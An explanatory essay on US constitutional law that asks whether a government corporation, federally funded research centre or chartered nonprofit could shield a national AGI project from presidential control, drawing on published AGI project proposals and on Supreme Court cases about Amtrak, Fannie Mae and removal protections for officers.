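# Government corporations, federal research centres and chartered nonprofits as shields for a US AGI project against presidential control

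## What is a national AGI project, and why give it a separate legal body?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Private companies are doing most of the work towards it. Since 2024, a congressional commission, several think tanks and some independent researchers have considered whether the US government should take over that work, or at least fund and steer it, much as it did with the atomic bomb in the Second World War. A national AGI project is one that the US government owns, runs or mostly funds.

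The legal form of such a project affects who can give it orders. Article II of the Constitution gives the President the executive power, which is the power to carry out federal law. The President chooses the heads of the departments and can dismiss them, so a project inside the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense would ultimately take its orders from the President. Congress could instead create a corporation, fund a research centre run by a university or a company, or charter a nonprofit, all of which it has done before for work of national importance. A legal arrangement insulates a body if it makes it harder for the President to direct the body or replace its leaders. Whether any of these alternatives would insulate an AGI project is a question of US constitutional law that most people who have proposed such projects have not addressed.

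### What the published proposals would create

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made the proposal that later writers keep citing. Its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The Commission named no legal body to house the programme. It asked for broad multiyear authority for the executive branch to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for an instruction to the defense secretary to give AI supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Orders would run from the President through the departments to the contractors, roughly as they did in the original Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves of the Army ran that project under the secretary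 of war, and companies and universities did much of the work under contract.

Earlier that year the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar. In *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, the government ends up "at the helm", the leading labs merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power. A January 2025 memo from a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, is more exact about the chain of command. The memo calls for several "moonshot" programmes at once, including an AGI computing cluster on a military installation in the Washington area, run by a general under the oversight of the President's "AI czar". A steering committee modelled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940 would report directly to the President. The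 think tank wants presidential control because it expects this to speed up the work.

The closest existing example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. According to the Hamiltonian Journal, the Energy Department leads the programme through its 17 national laboratories. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The programme focuses on AI for scientific research rather than AGI itself, but it shows that a President needs little from Congress to start a large AI programme inside an existing department.

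Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and an article in Lawfare recommends the Apollo programme as a broader template. Using Apollo as the model instead makes little difference to who is in charge, because NASA, which ran the programme, is an executive agency whose administrator the President can fire.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) comes closer to choosing a legal form. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists about a project to build superintelligence, which they define as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They conclude that if one department is to oversee the project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, some of them government employees, doubted that the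 government could run frontier AI work from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore have the existing labs do the technical work in a public-private partnership. They would limit the department to high-level supervision and to close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the integrity of the chain of command. They mention in a footnote that the department could instead sponsor a consortium of federally funded research centres to oversee the project, but do not discuss whether that would put any distance between the project and the President.

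The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* also proposes a federal research centre. The Commerce Department would sponsor the laboratory, which would help it with technical standards, export controls and the reliability of advanced systems. The proposal aims to give the administration better technical help, not to make the laboratory independent of it.

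*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives a more detailed plan for restraint inside the government. It assumes that the US has already put AGI development under its direct control, takes no position on whether that is wise, and proposes ways to make it less dangerous. It names no corporation or other separate body. Its main restraint is a civilian-led Board of technical experts with binding legal authority from Congress. The Board would approve or forbid training a large model at each new threshold of computing power, and using a new model inside the project for particular kinds of research. At set checkpoints, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The checkpoints come before and after the main training run, before internal use, and before the model gets wider access to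 data or systems. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the Board agreed.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes the Board's design from nuclear regulation. The President appoints the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board with the Senate's consent, and no more than three of its five seats may go to one party. But that board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department must answer and may reject. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members make binding rules for reactors, is the closer model. Under this plan, the only power the President keeps outright is to order an immediate halt to training. If the staff start a pause, the Board makes the final decision on whether training resumes. Hastings-Woodhouse does not settle how a Board member could be removed. This is an important gap, because a President who can dismiss members at will can dismiss the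 ones who vote no. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the wider danger of concentrated power as serious but leaves it to others.

Two alternatives would move control away from the US executive branch. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, sets out a draft treaty for the first, an "Intelsat for AGI". (Intelsat was the intergovernmental organisation that built a global satellite communications network.) A board of governors representing the investing countries would run the project, and companies would develop the AI under contract. Votes would be allocated by investment, with 52% going to the United States. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the American governor could decide them alone, ordinarily on the President's instructions. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the models or whether to deploy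 them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, all founding members would hold kill switches, and each would keep only a part of the encrypted model.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, relies on private property instead. "AGI Corp" would be an ordinary company or a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. People and governments worldwide could buy its shares. Its own directors and managers would run it, but the US government could block unsafe products and even halt development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. Bostrom calls this a kind of dual veto, since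 the company and the government would each have real power. To protect the company's power, the government would promise not to nationalise it, and the company would place data centres and other assets overseas so that a seizure would yield less. This is not a national project unless the government becomes the main funder, though Bostrom allows for a public-private partnership as the most government-involved version.

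None of these plans puts a frontier AI laboratory inside a US government corporation, and the wider debate mentions the form only in passing. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants a national infrastructure bank for AGI, modelled partly on the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, which are both government corporations. OpenAI (2024) listed the Tennessee Valley Authority, another government corporation, alongside the Manhattan Project and the interstate highways, but as an example of large-scale building, not as a legal form for a lab.

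The most useful precedent is the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company discussed in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The US government set up Comsat under a 1962 act to manage Intelsat, which it did for Intelsat's first 15 years. Under that act, the President named three of Comsat's fifteen directors, with the Senate's consent, and shareholders elected the other twelve. The President also supervised the company's dealings with foreign governments. However, Forethought focuses on Intelsat, the international body, and the 2026 proposal does not call for a new Comsat to run an American lab.

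Public ownership has also come back into American politics in 2026, through proposals aimed at AI companies. According to Semafor's *Debatable*, Senator Bernie Sanders wants these companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, which a sovereign wealth fund would hold for the public, and President Trump has shown interest in a similar idea. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, would nationalize them outright. If the public holds shares, control still depends on who votes those shares and who can fire that person.

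A ruler who wants to break the law today needs soldiers, police, analysts and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Bostrom points out that AGI could automate much of their work and so make coups easier. Harris and Harris imagine one person at a console launching a crippling cyberattack without anyone else's approval or even knowledge, and they warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could come to hold more power than any leader in history. Secrecy adds to the danger because tighter security leaves fewer people in control. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, then Vice President, learned of it after Franklin Roosevelt died. A post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that much weaker systems would be enough to extend the President's practical reach in emergency powers, law enforcement, control of information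 and national security operations, all within current constitutional doctrine. Forethought lists a lower risk of AI-enabled dictatorship among the advantages of an international project over a US-only one. However, Harris and Harris also want the project to answer to elected representatives, and the President is an elected official, so insulating the project from presidential control has a drawback as well as a benefit.

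### The legal forms

An executive agency, such as the Department of Energy, is a part of the executive branch that Congress creates and funds to carry out federal law. The President can fire the department's secretary for any reason, and its staff are federal employees.

A government corporation is a corporation that Congress creates by statute to carry out a public purpose, and that the government wholly or partly owns or controls. It can usually sue and be sued, sign contracts and earn revenue in its own name. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933, is wholly owned by the government. Welton (2025) describes it as the third largest generator of electricity in the United States, supplying 153 local power companies, and as "unique among federal agencies". A corporation can also be a federal agency, and the general definition of "executive agency" in the federal law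 on government employment includes government corporations by name.

A mixed-ownership corporation normally combines private money with a public purpose. For example, Congress provided for the eleven Federal Home Loan Banks by statute, but their member lenders own the stock. The label does not reliably indicate ownership, since the statutory list of mixed-ownership corporations also includes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which has no private shareholders.

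That list comes from the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945. By the end of the war federal agencies had set up dozens of corporations, some of them under state law, and Congress had lost track of what they were doing with public money. The Act contains four rules that matter for an AGI project:

- No agency may create or acquire a corporation to act for it unless Congress has specifically authorised it to do so. A President could not found a national AGI corporation by executive order.
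- Each wholly owned corporation must send the President a yearly budget, which then goes to Congress.
- Government corporations must undergo audits.
- Most of them need the Treasury's approval for the terms on which they borrow.

The Act applies only to the corporations it names, so Congress can leave a new one off the list. Each corporation's own statute, not the Act, governs how its directors are hired and fired.

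A federally funded research centre (FFRDC) differs in that the government controls it through a contract. A federal agency, the sponsor, pays for most of the research, and a university, nonprofit or company runs the centre. The Energy Department now sponsors Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Manhattan Project's scientists designed the bomb, and a private company, Triad National Security, manages it. Most of the staff work for Triad rather than the government.

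A chartered nonprofit is a nonprofit body that an act of Congress creates or recognises. Its board may be public, private or mixed. The American Red Cross, for example, has held a congressional charter since 1900. It gets most of its money from donations and service fees. Private citizens govern it, although the President appoints the board chair.

### Officers, and the ways to lose a job

A President's control over the people who run these bodies depends first on whether they are "officers of the United States". Broadly, an officer is someone who holds a continuing federal post and exercises significant authority under federal law. Other federal workers are employees, and people outside the government are neither.

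The Constitution divides officers into two ranks. The President must nominate a principal officer, such as a cabinet secretary, and the Senate must consent. An inferior officer works under the supervision of a principal officer, and Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint them. "Inferior" refers to rank, not to the importance of the work, so the person who decides whether a dangerous model goes into use could well be an inferior officer if a Senate-confirmed official can overrule the decision.

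The Constitution provides for impeachment and mentions no other way to remove an officer, so Congress and the courts have had to work out the rest. A President can dismiss an at-will official for any reason or none, but can dismiss an official with for-cause protection only for a reason listed in the statute, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A disagreement over policy is not normally one of the listed reasons.

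Suppose an official refuses to approve a training run that the President wants. If the official serves at will, the President can replace them the same day. If the official has for-cause protection, the President must allege some failing other than the refusal, which the official can contest in court. How much of this protection Congress may still grant depends mainly on Trump v. Slaughter, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026.

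### The model corporation

Since nobody has published a design for an AGI lab in the form of a government corporation, it helps to have a specific one to test against the law. Call it the National AGI Corporation, or the model corporation for short. It is hypothetical, and its statute would contain these terms:

- Seven directors govern the corporation, on six-year terms that expire at different times.
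- The President names five directors with the Senate's consent. Private investors name the other two.
- All seven are removable only for cause.
- The board picks a chief executive, who serves at its pleasure, and a chief safety officer, who is removable only for cause.
- Under its charter the corporation is not an agency of the United States government.

The directors' long terms help limit presidential control. If the five presidential seats come up at even intervals, one falls vacant about every fourteen months. A President in a single four-year term would then fill three of them, or four with lucky timing, and it takes four votes to control a board of seven. A President with two full terms would fill all five. Early resignations would speed this up. The model corporation therefore still lets a President change the board, but only after waiting for vacancies and obtaining the Senate's consent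 for each new director.

The for-cause clauses are meant to stop a President from skipping the wait. Suppose that this time the chief safety officer objects to the training run. The officer has two layers of protection. The President cannot dismiss the officer directly, because the statute gives that power to the board, which can use it only for cause. If the directors refuse, the President can change the majority only by finding cause to remove enough of them.

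The two investor seats attract private money and put two people on the board who don't owe their positions to the President. They are also legally vulnerable. If a court decides the corporation is part of the government, its directors are very likely officers of the United States, and the Constitution does not let private investors appoint such officers.

The remaining clause, that the corporation is not a government agency, is meant to exempt the whole structure from the rules on officers. Congress put similar language in the 1962 act that founded Comsat and the 1970 act that created Amtrak, the national passenger railway.

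## When does a corporation count as part of the government?

The model corporation's disclaimer of agency status would have almost no effect in a constitutional dispute. The Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government in 1995 and 2015 despite a similar disclaimer. Under those decisions, the model corporation would almost certainly be part of the government too.

### The rejected billboard

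In November 1992 Michael Lebron, who makes billboard displays about public issues, signed a contract for billboard space at Amtrak's Penn Station in New York. According to Chemerinsky's account of *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.*, 513 U.S. 374 (1995), Lebron's photomontage attacked the Coors beer company over its conservative politics. An Amtrak vice president rejected the display because Amtrak did not allow political advertising on that billboard.

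Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which protects speech against the government but not against private companies. His lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights recount in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (Amtrak)* that Amtrak argued it could not be a government entity, whatever its ties to the federal government, because its charter disclaimed agency status. The trial court sided with Lebron, but the appeals court sided with Amtrak.

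Scalia (1995), in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, wrote for eight of the nine justices and agreed with Lebron that Amtrak was governmental. He held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes when three conditions are met:

- The government created the corporation by special law, meaning a statute written for that corporation.
- It did so to further governmental objectives.
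- It keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

Amtrak met all three conditions. Congress created it to keep passenger trains running, and the President appointed most of its board. Scalia reasoned that if the label decided whether a corporation was part of the government, the government could escape its constitutional duties simply by doing its work through a corporation.

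A law declaring that a corporation is not part of the government still has some legal effect. Congress decides whom its statutes cover, so such a disclaimer can exempt a corporation from the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the procedures agencies must follow when they make rules. It can also remove government privileges such as sovereign immunity, which prevents people from suing the government without its consent. But it cannot settle what constitutional rights people have against the corporation.

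The model corporation's disclaimer might therefore exempt the corporation from statutes that let outsiders see and challenge what agencies do, without protecting its directors from the President. Congress could prevent that exemption by naming the statutes it wants to apply, as it has done for Amtrak with the Freedom of Information Act.

A corporation that counts as part of the government must obey the Constitution, but it can still win a constitutional lawsuit. When Lebron's case went back to the appeals court after his victory, the judges ruled that Amtrak could reject his billboard because its refusal to take political advertising was reasonable and did not favour one viewpoint over another. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in May 1996.

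O'Connor (1995), the only dissenter, thought the Court should not have considered Amtrak's status. Lebron had told the lower courts that he was not calling Amtrak a government entity, which helped him avoid earlier rulings that it wasn't one, and O'Connor would have bound him to that concession. She would have asked only whether the government was responsible for Amtrak's rejection of his display, and she concluded that it was not. The advertising policy came from the Pennsylvania Railroad, a private predecessor of Amtrak. The vice president who applied it was not a presidential appointee, and the board had not told him to reject the display.

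Scalia's test decides whether the corporation as a whole is part of the government, while O'Connor would have courts examine its decisions one at a time. She did not argue that Amtrak failed his three conditions, so her dissent gives the model corporation little help.

### Amtrak's train standards

The 1995 decision concerned free speech. But a President who tried to fire the model corporation's directors would start a dispute about the separation of powers, the Constitution's division of authority among Congress, the President and the courts. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counts as part of the government in such disputes too.

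Amtrak runs most of its trains on tracks that freight railroads own, and since 1973 federal law has given its trains preference over freight. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, an agency in the Transportation Department, to write performance standards together. The 2010 standards required Amtrak trains to be on time 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the route and the year. They also allowed at most 900 minutes of delay per 10,000 train-miles for which the freight railroads were responsible. Amtrak's own conductors decided who was responsible for each delay.

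These standards mattered to freight railroads because the Surface Transportation Board, another federal agency, could investigate if a passenger train's on-time rate fell below 80% for two quarters in a row. If the Board found that a freight railroad had failed to give Amtrak preference, it could order the railroad to pay Amtrak damages.

The freight railroads' trade association sued, arguing that Congress had given regulatory power to a private company. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 2013. It treated Amtrak's statute as decisive because Congress had declared there that Amtrak was not a government agency and had ordered it to operate as a for-profit corporation.

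No justice accepted that view in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for eight of them, looked at how Amtrak was owned and run:

- The Secretary of Transportation held all of Amtrak's preferred stock and most of its common stock.
- The Secretary sat on the nine-member board with seven directors whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. These eight chose Amtrak's president. Congress capped the directors' salaries, and the executive branch considered the appointed directors removable at will.
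- Congress and the executive branch supervised Amtrak closely. Amtrak had to send them annual reports, answer freedom-of-information requests in any year it received a subsidy, and keep an inspector general. Congress held frequent hearings on its budget, routes and prices.
- Amtrak had public goals set by statute, such as reduced fares for elderly and disabled passengers and transport during national disasters. Congress had even required it to keep a route between Louisiana and Florida.
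- Amtrak had received more than $41 billion in federal subsidies in its first 43 years, and recently more than $1 billion a year.

Kennedy relied on the combination and did not say which of these facts were essential. He took from the 1995 case the principle that the practical reality of federal control outweighs a disclaimer in the charter. That was a free-speech case, but he reasoned that the principle should apply here because the separation of powers, like the right to free speech, protects individuals.

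At-will removal is the one item in Kennedy's account that the model corporation clearly lacks, because its directors could be dismissed only for cause. Its lawyers could make only a weak argument that this makes the corporation less governmental. Scalia's conditions concern who appoints the directors, not who can dismiss them. In Free Enterprise Fund, a 2010 Supreme Court case, both sides accepted that an audit regulator was part of the government even though its members were well protected from removal.

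### A corporation that regulates its rivals

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit, where Amtrak's governmental status was no longer in doubt. The freight railroads now argued that even a government body may not regulate its competitors for its own gain. Writing for a three-judge panel in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, Brown (2016) agreed and held that the 2008 law violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which requires the government to treat people fairly before it burdens their liberty or property.

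Brown relied on Carter v. Carter Coal, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for the whole industry. She thought Amtrak's interests were just as plain. Its statute required it to maximise revenue, and its officers could earn more than their counterparts at other railroads in any year when Amtrak received no federal assistance. Amtrak also competed with the freight railroads for track, though not for passengers. The government argued that Amtrak had public duties too and answered to federal officials. Brown replied that neither fact removed its financial interest in the standards. In her view, Congress can let a body it charters compete in a market or regulate that market, but not both.

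An AGI corporation could easily end up regulating its own competitors. It would compete with private AI labs for chips, electricity and researchers, much as Amtrak competed with freight railroads for track. If Congress also let it set security standards for those labs, or license their largest training runs, it could use that power to make their training slower or more expensive.

The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical about three carmakers. Congress lets company A regulate companies B and C, and A makes them supply it with valuable inputs on preferential terms. Justice Kennedy asked essentially this question at the Supreme Court argument. The government's lawyer seemed to accept that such an arrangement would be constitutionally doubtful, but denied that it described Amtrak. An AGI corporation that could order private labs to give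 it computing time would look a lot like company A.

The corporation would have a better defence if it had no duty to earn a profit. Brown contrasted Amtrak with ordinary government bodies, which do not try to maximise revenue, and a publicly funded lab without shareholders would be more like those bodies. The model corporation could not easily make this argument because it has private investors who name two of its directors. It is also unclear whether a court would count a lab's wish to be the first to build AGI as the kind of self-interest Brown objected to, since her reasoning was about money.

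A later ruling in the same case shows how Congress could keep some of the corporation's expertise. Under the 2008 law, if Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration could not agree on the standards, either could request binding arbitration. Millett (2018), in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, held for a two-judge majority that the arbitration clause was the source of the violation, because it let Amtrak get standards adopted over the agency's objection. She severed the clause, striking it out and leaving the rest of the statute in force. Amtrak could still help write the standards, but none could take effect unless the agency agreed.

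Judge David Tatel dissented. He read the 2016 ruling as barring Amtrak from any part in developing the standards and would have struck down the whole section of the law. The full court declined to rehear the case.

In Millett's view, the AGI corporation could draft technical standards for private labs so long as a neutral federal agency could refuse them. This would probably satisfy due process, but it would also restore some presidential control. If the Commerce or Energy Department held the veto, the President could control its use by firing the department's secretary, however well Congress had protected the corporation's own directors from removal.

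Brown also found a fault in the arbitrator's appointment. She reasoned that the power to set binding rules for an industry made the arbitrator an officer of the United States, and a principal officer because nobody could review the arbitrator's decision. But the 2008 law had the Surface Transportation Board, not the President, appoint the arbitrator.

The model corporation's chief safety officer might have the same problem. The board chooses the officer, and that would be hard to defend if Congress also gave the officer the final say over which training runs private labs may carry out. Congress could probably fix this by letting the Senate-confirmed directors overrule the officer. But then a President who had won over those directors could get the officer's refusal reversed without firing anyone.

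The D.C. Circuit never decided whether a government corporation may regulate others when the President appoints only some of its directors. The freight railroads raised the question because Amtrak's president, whom the other directors chose, had a vote. Brown did not need to answer it, and by 2018 it was moot, because Congress had changed the law in 2015 to require presidential appointment and Senate consent for every voting director. The model corporation's two investor seats would raise the question again in a harder form, because private investors would choose those directors and the President's appointees would have no say.

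### Conrail, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Conrail was a railroad that grew out of a 1973 act of Congress, which *In re Consolidated Rail Corp* (Urbina, 1994) describes as a response to the bankruptcies of major railroads in the Northeast. In 1974 the Supreme Court said that federal representation on Conrail's board did not make the company a federal instrumentality. Scalia had to distinguish that case in 1995, and he did so on the ground that the government's control of Conrail was temporary. This is why his third condition includes the word "permanent".

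The word mattered again after the 2008 financial crisis. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are corporations that buy home loans from lenders and bundle them into securities that they guarantee. Congress chartered both, but private shareholders owned them. When they neared collapse, Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which took control of both companies as conservator in September 2008. Its job was to restore them to health or wind them up.

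Caroline Herron, a contractor at Fannie Mae, claimed that the company ended her work because she had criticised how it ran a federal mortgage-relief programme. To sue under the First Amendment, she had to show that Fannie Mae was part of the government. A unanimous D.C. Circuit panel that included Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, ruled against her in *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (Sentelle, 2017). Fannie Mae met Scalia's first two conditions, since Congress had created it to serve national housing goals. It failed the third because a conservatorship is temporary by nature, even when it has no end date.

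Herron argued that the 2015 Amtrak decision had replaced the strict requirement of permanence with a broader look at practical control. Sentelle disagreed, reasoning that the Court had no occasion to reconsider the requirement in 2015 because it had already found in 1995 that the government's control of Amtrak was permanent.

In *Montilla v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (Lynch, 2021), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, applied the same rule after almost thirteen years of conservatorship. Two Rhode Island borrowers argued that Fannie Mae had foreclosed on their properties without adequate notice or a hearing. A federal trial judge had accepted that argument in a similar case, finding that the government's control was in effect permanent because only the government could end it. The First Circuit rejected the argument. It also held that the housing agency, though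 a federal agency, was not acting as the government when it used Fannie Mae's private contract rights.

The trial judge described more realistically who was in charge. But the D.C., First and Fourth Circuits have all treated conservatorship as temporary, so a court would probably start from that rule in a case about an AGI corporation.

Before the crisis, Freddie Mac counted as private because the government named too few of its directors. In a 1996 ruling that Sentelle cites, the Ninth Circuit found that Freddie Mac met the first two conditions, but that the government did not control its operations through its appointees.

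### Testing the model corporation

The model corporation meets all three of Scalia's conditions. Congress would create it by special statute, to pursue a national objective, and the President would have permanent authority to appoint five of its seven directors. The two investor seats would not change this. When Lebron sued, Amtrak's board also had directors whom the President did not appoint.

If a court finds that the corporation is part of the government, the Constitution would limit what the corporation can do to people, and the President would have a claim to control it. Congress cannot have one consequence without the other. If the corporation offered an AI system to the public and cut off users because of their political opinions, those users could sue under the First Amendment, as Lebron did. The President could argue that the directors carry out federal law and that Article II therefore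 lets him dismiss them.

Even if a corporation counts as part of the government, the President's argument could still fail. The corporation in the Court's 2015 case helped write rules for other companies. One that only built and tested its own models could reply that its directors exercise much less executive power. But the directors would then be arguing that Congress may protect government officers from removal, and could no longer argue that they work for a private company outside Article II.

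#### A minority of government directors

If the President names three of the seven directors and private investors elect the other four, the corporation fails the third condition, as Freddie Mac did before 2008. Comsat would also fail it, because shareholders elected most of its directors. A court would probably treat this version of the corporation as private, so the President would have no constitutional claim to dismiss the four investor directors.

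An AGI lab with a private board majority would be less certain than Freddie Mac to count as private. Scalia held that a corporation that meets his three conditions is governmental. Lower courts have since treated the third condition as necessary, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on a corporation with a private board majority and federal control of nearly everything else. If the government owned most of the stock, paid for the data centres and set the research goals by statute, a judge could rely on Kennedy's point about practical control and find the corporation governmental anyway. Congress would reduce that risk by giving the corporation more freedom in its daily work.

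Private status would also have disadvantages. The First Amendment would no longer protect users and staff from the corporation, and Congress could not give it power to regulate other labs unless a public official controlled how it used that power. Anyone who bought enough shares to elect four directors would control the project.

#### Temporary government control

In this version, the President appoints five directors for the corporation's first ten years, and then investors elect the whole board. Conrail is the closest precedent, and the Fannie Mae rulings suggest that ten years of presidential appointments is not too long. The corporation could therefore count as private even while the appointees ran it.

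That would be a poor outcome for anyone worried about concentrated power. The corporation could well build AGI in the first ten years, while the President's chosen directors control the work. People the corporation harms during that time might have no constitutional claim against it. Congress could also extend the ten years, though a court might eventually decide that control Congress keeps renewing is permanent.

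The precedents are also less reliable here because outsiders brought all of these cases to claim rights against the companies. The housing agency's lawyers defeated those claims by arguing that Fannie Mae was private. If a President wanted to fire the directors of an AGI corporation, the government's lawyers would have good reason to argue that the corporation was part of the government. None of these courts had to decide whether a for-cause clause protects presidential appointees on the board of a temporarily controlled company.

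#### Government funding alone

Suppose that instead of creating a corporation, Congress pays nearly all the costs of an existing private lab. The lab is chartered under state law and its owners choose its board, so it fails Scalia's first and third conditions, and public money does not make up for that. O'Connor cited Rendell-Baker v. Kohn, a 1982 case about a private school that got 90% to 99% of its budget from public funds. The school fired several employees, who claimed that it had violated their constitutional rights. The Supreme Court held that the dismissals were private decisions, because no state regulation had compelled or even influenced them.

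When the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government in 2015, it relied on the railroad's $41 billion in subsidies only in combination with federal ownership, appointments and supervision. A lab that received federal subsidies without those other ties would very likely stay private, and the President could not remove its directors under Article II. Individual decisions could still count as government action if officials forced them on the lab. For example, if a federal agency ordered the lab to cut off a critic's access to its models, the critic could argue that the government was responsible for it.

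## Can Congress protect the people who run it from being fired?

Congress can write into the model corporation's statute that its directors may be fired only for cause, but courts would probably no longer enforce that protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, although their statute allows removal only for cause. The ruling covers officers who exercise executive power. A corporation that licensed other labs' training runs would clearly exercise it, while one that only did research could argue that it does not. This section assumes for now that the model corporation's directors exercise executive power.

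### The cases before 2010

The modern law on removing officials begins with Myers v. United States (1926). An 1876 law required the President to get the Senate's consent before removing a postmaster, but President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without it. The Supreme Court held that the law was unconstitutional. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, reasoned that a President cannot execute the laws alone and so must be free to remove assistants for whom he can no longer be responsible.

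The Court soon made an exception. President Franklin Roosevelt did not want a staunch conservative on the FTC during the New Deal, so he fired William Humphrey without giving a cause, although the commission's statute required one. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They described the FTC's work as mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning that it helped Congress and the courts more than the President, and held that Congress could therefore protect commissioners from being fired without cause. Congress later created dozens of agencies whose leaders had similar protection.

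In Morrison v. Olson (1988), the Court ruled seven to one that Congress could protect an inferior officer from being fired without good cause. The officer was an independent counsel, whom a special court appointed to investigate crimes by senior officials. Only the attorney general could dismiss her, and only for good cause. The Court upheld this limit even though prosecution is plainly executive work, partly because the President could still act through the attorney general, who serves at will.

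### A nonprofit with two layers of protection

The closest precedent for the model corporation's chief safety officer comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to police the firms that audit public companies. The board was formally a private nonprofit corporation, and its members did not count as government officers or employees under other statutes, so it could pay far more than the government does. By the time of the lawsuit that followed, its chairman earned $673,000 a year and the other four members $547,000 each.

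The board had the powers of a regulator. Every firm that audited public companies had to register with it, pay it an annual fee and obey its rules. The board could fine a firm up to $15 million or permanently bar it from auditing public companies. Anyone who wilfully broke the board's rules committed a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appointed and supervised the board's five members.

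The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspected a Nevada accounting firm, Beckstead and Watts, criticised its auditing and opened a formal investigation. The firm and the Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit to which it belonged, sued, arguing that the board's members held executive power without answering to the President. In the Supreme Court case, *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), both sides accepted that the board was part of the government under the 1995 Amtrak ruling, even though Congress had labelled it private, and that its members were officers of the United States.

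The SEC could remove a board member only after a formal hearing, and only if it found that the member had wilfully broken the securities laws or the board's own rules, wilfully abused the office, or failed without a reasonable excuse to enforce the rules. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that these grounds did not include cheating on taxes. Both sides assumed that the President could remove the SEC's commissioners only for cause. The SEC's statute has no removal clause, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in 2026, but presidents and courts had long treated the commissioners as if it did.

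Writing for five justices, Roberts held that Congress could not combine the two protections, mainly because of who would decide whether there was cause. In Morrison the attorney general decided, and the President could fire the attorney general at will, but here the decision belonged to commissioners whom the President could remove only for cause. If the President thinks a board member is neglecting the job and the commissioners disagree, he cannot dismiss the member. He cannot dismiss the commissioners either, unless their decision is so unreasonable that it itself amounts to neglect or malfeasance. The commissioners can tell the public that they are not responsible for the member's conduct because they had no legal ground to act, which leaves voters with nobody to hold to account.

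Roberts also asked why Congress should stop at two layers, and imagined officials inside a "Matryoshka doll of tenure protections". At argument, the government's lawyer had been unwilling to concede that even five layers would be too many. Roberts thought it did not matter that a President had signed the Act, because a President can choose to restrain himself but cannot bind his successors. Likewise, a President who wanted an AGI corporation to have an independent safety officer could leave that officer alone, but the next President could argue that the protection was void from the start.

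Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, attacks the idea that two layers are much worse than one. He took the commissioners' protection as given and asked what the board members' own protection added. He went through four cases:

- The President and the commission both want to keep a board member. Neither protection matters.
- Both want the member gone. The member's protection stops them unless they have cause.
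- The President wants the member gone, but the commission doesn't. The commissioners' protection lets them refuse, so the member's own protection is irrelevant.
- The commission wants the member gone, but the President doesn't. The member's protection helps the President.

Breyer concluded that striking down only the board members' protection would accomplish "virtually nothing". He thought judges should hesitate to overrule the elected branches on such a practical question. The House had passed the Act by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. He also argued that a President may gain from giving up control, because people are more likely to trust a technical decision if politicians can't punish whoever makes it.

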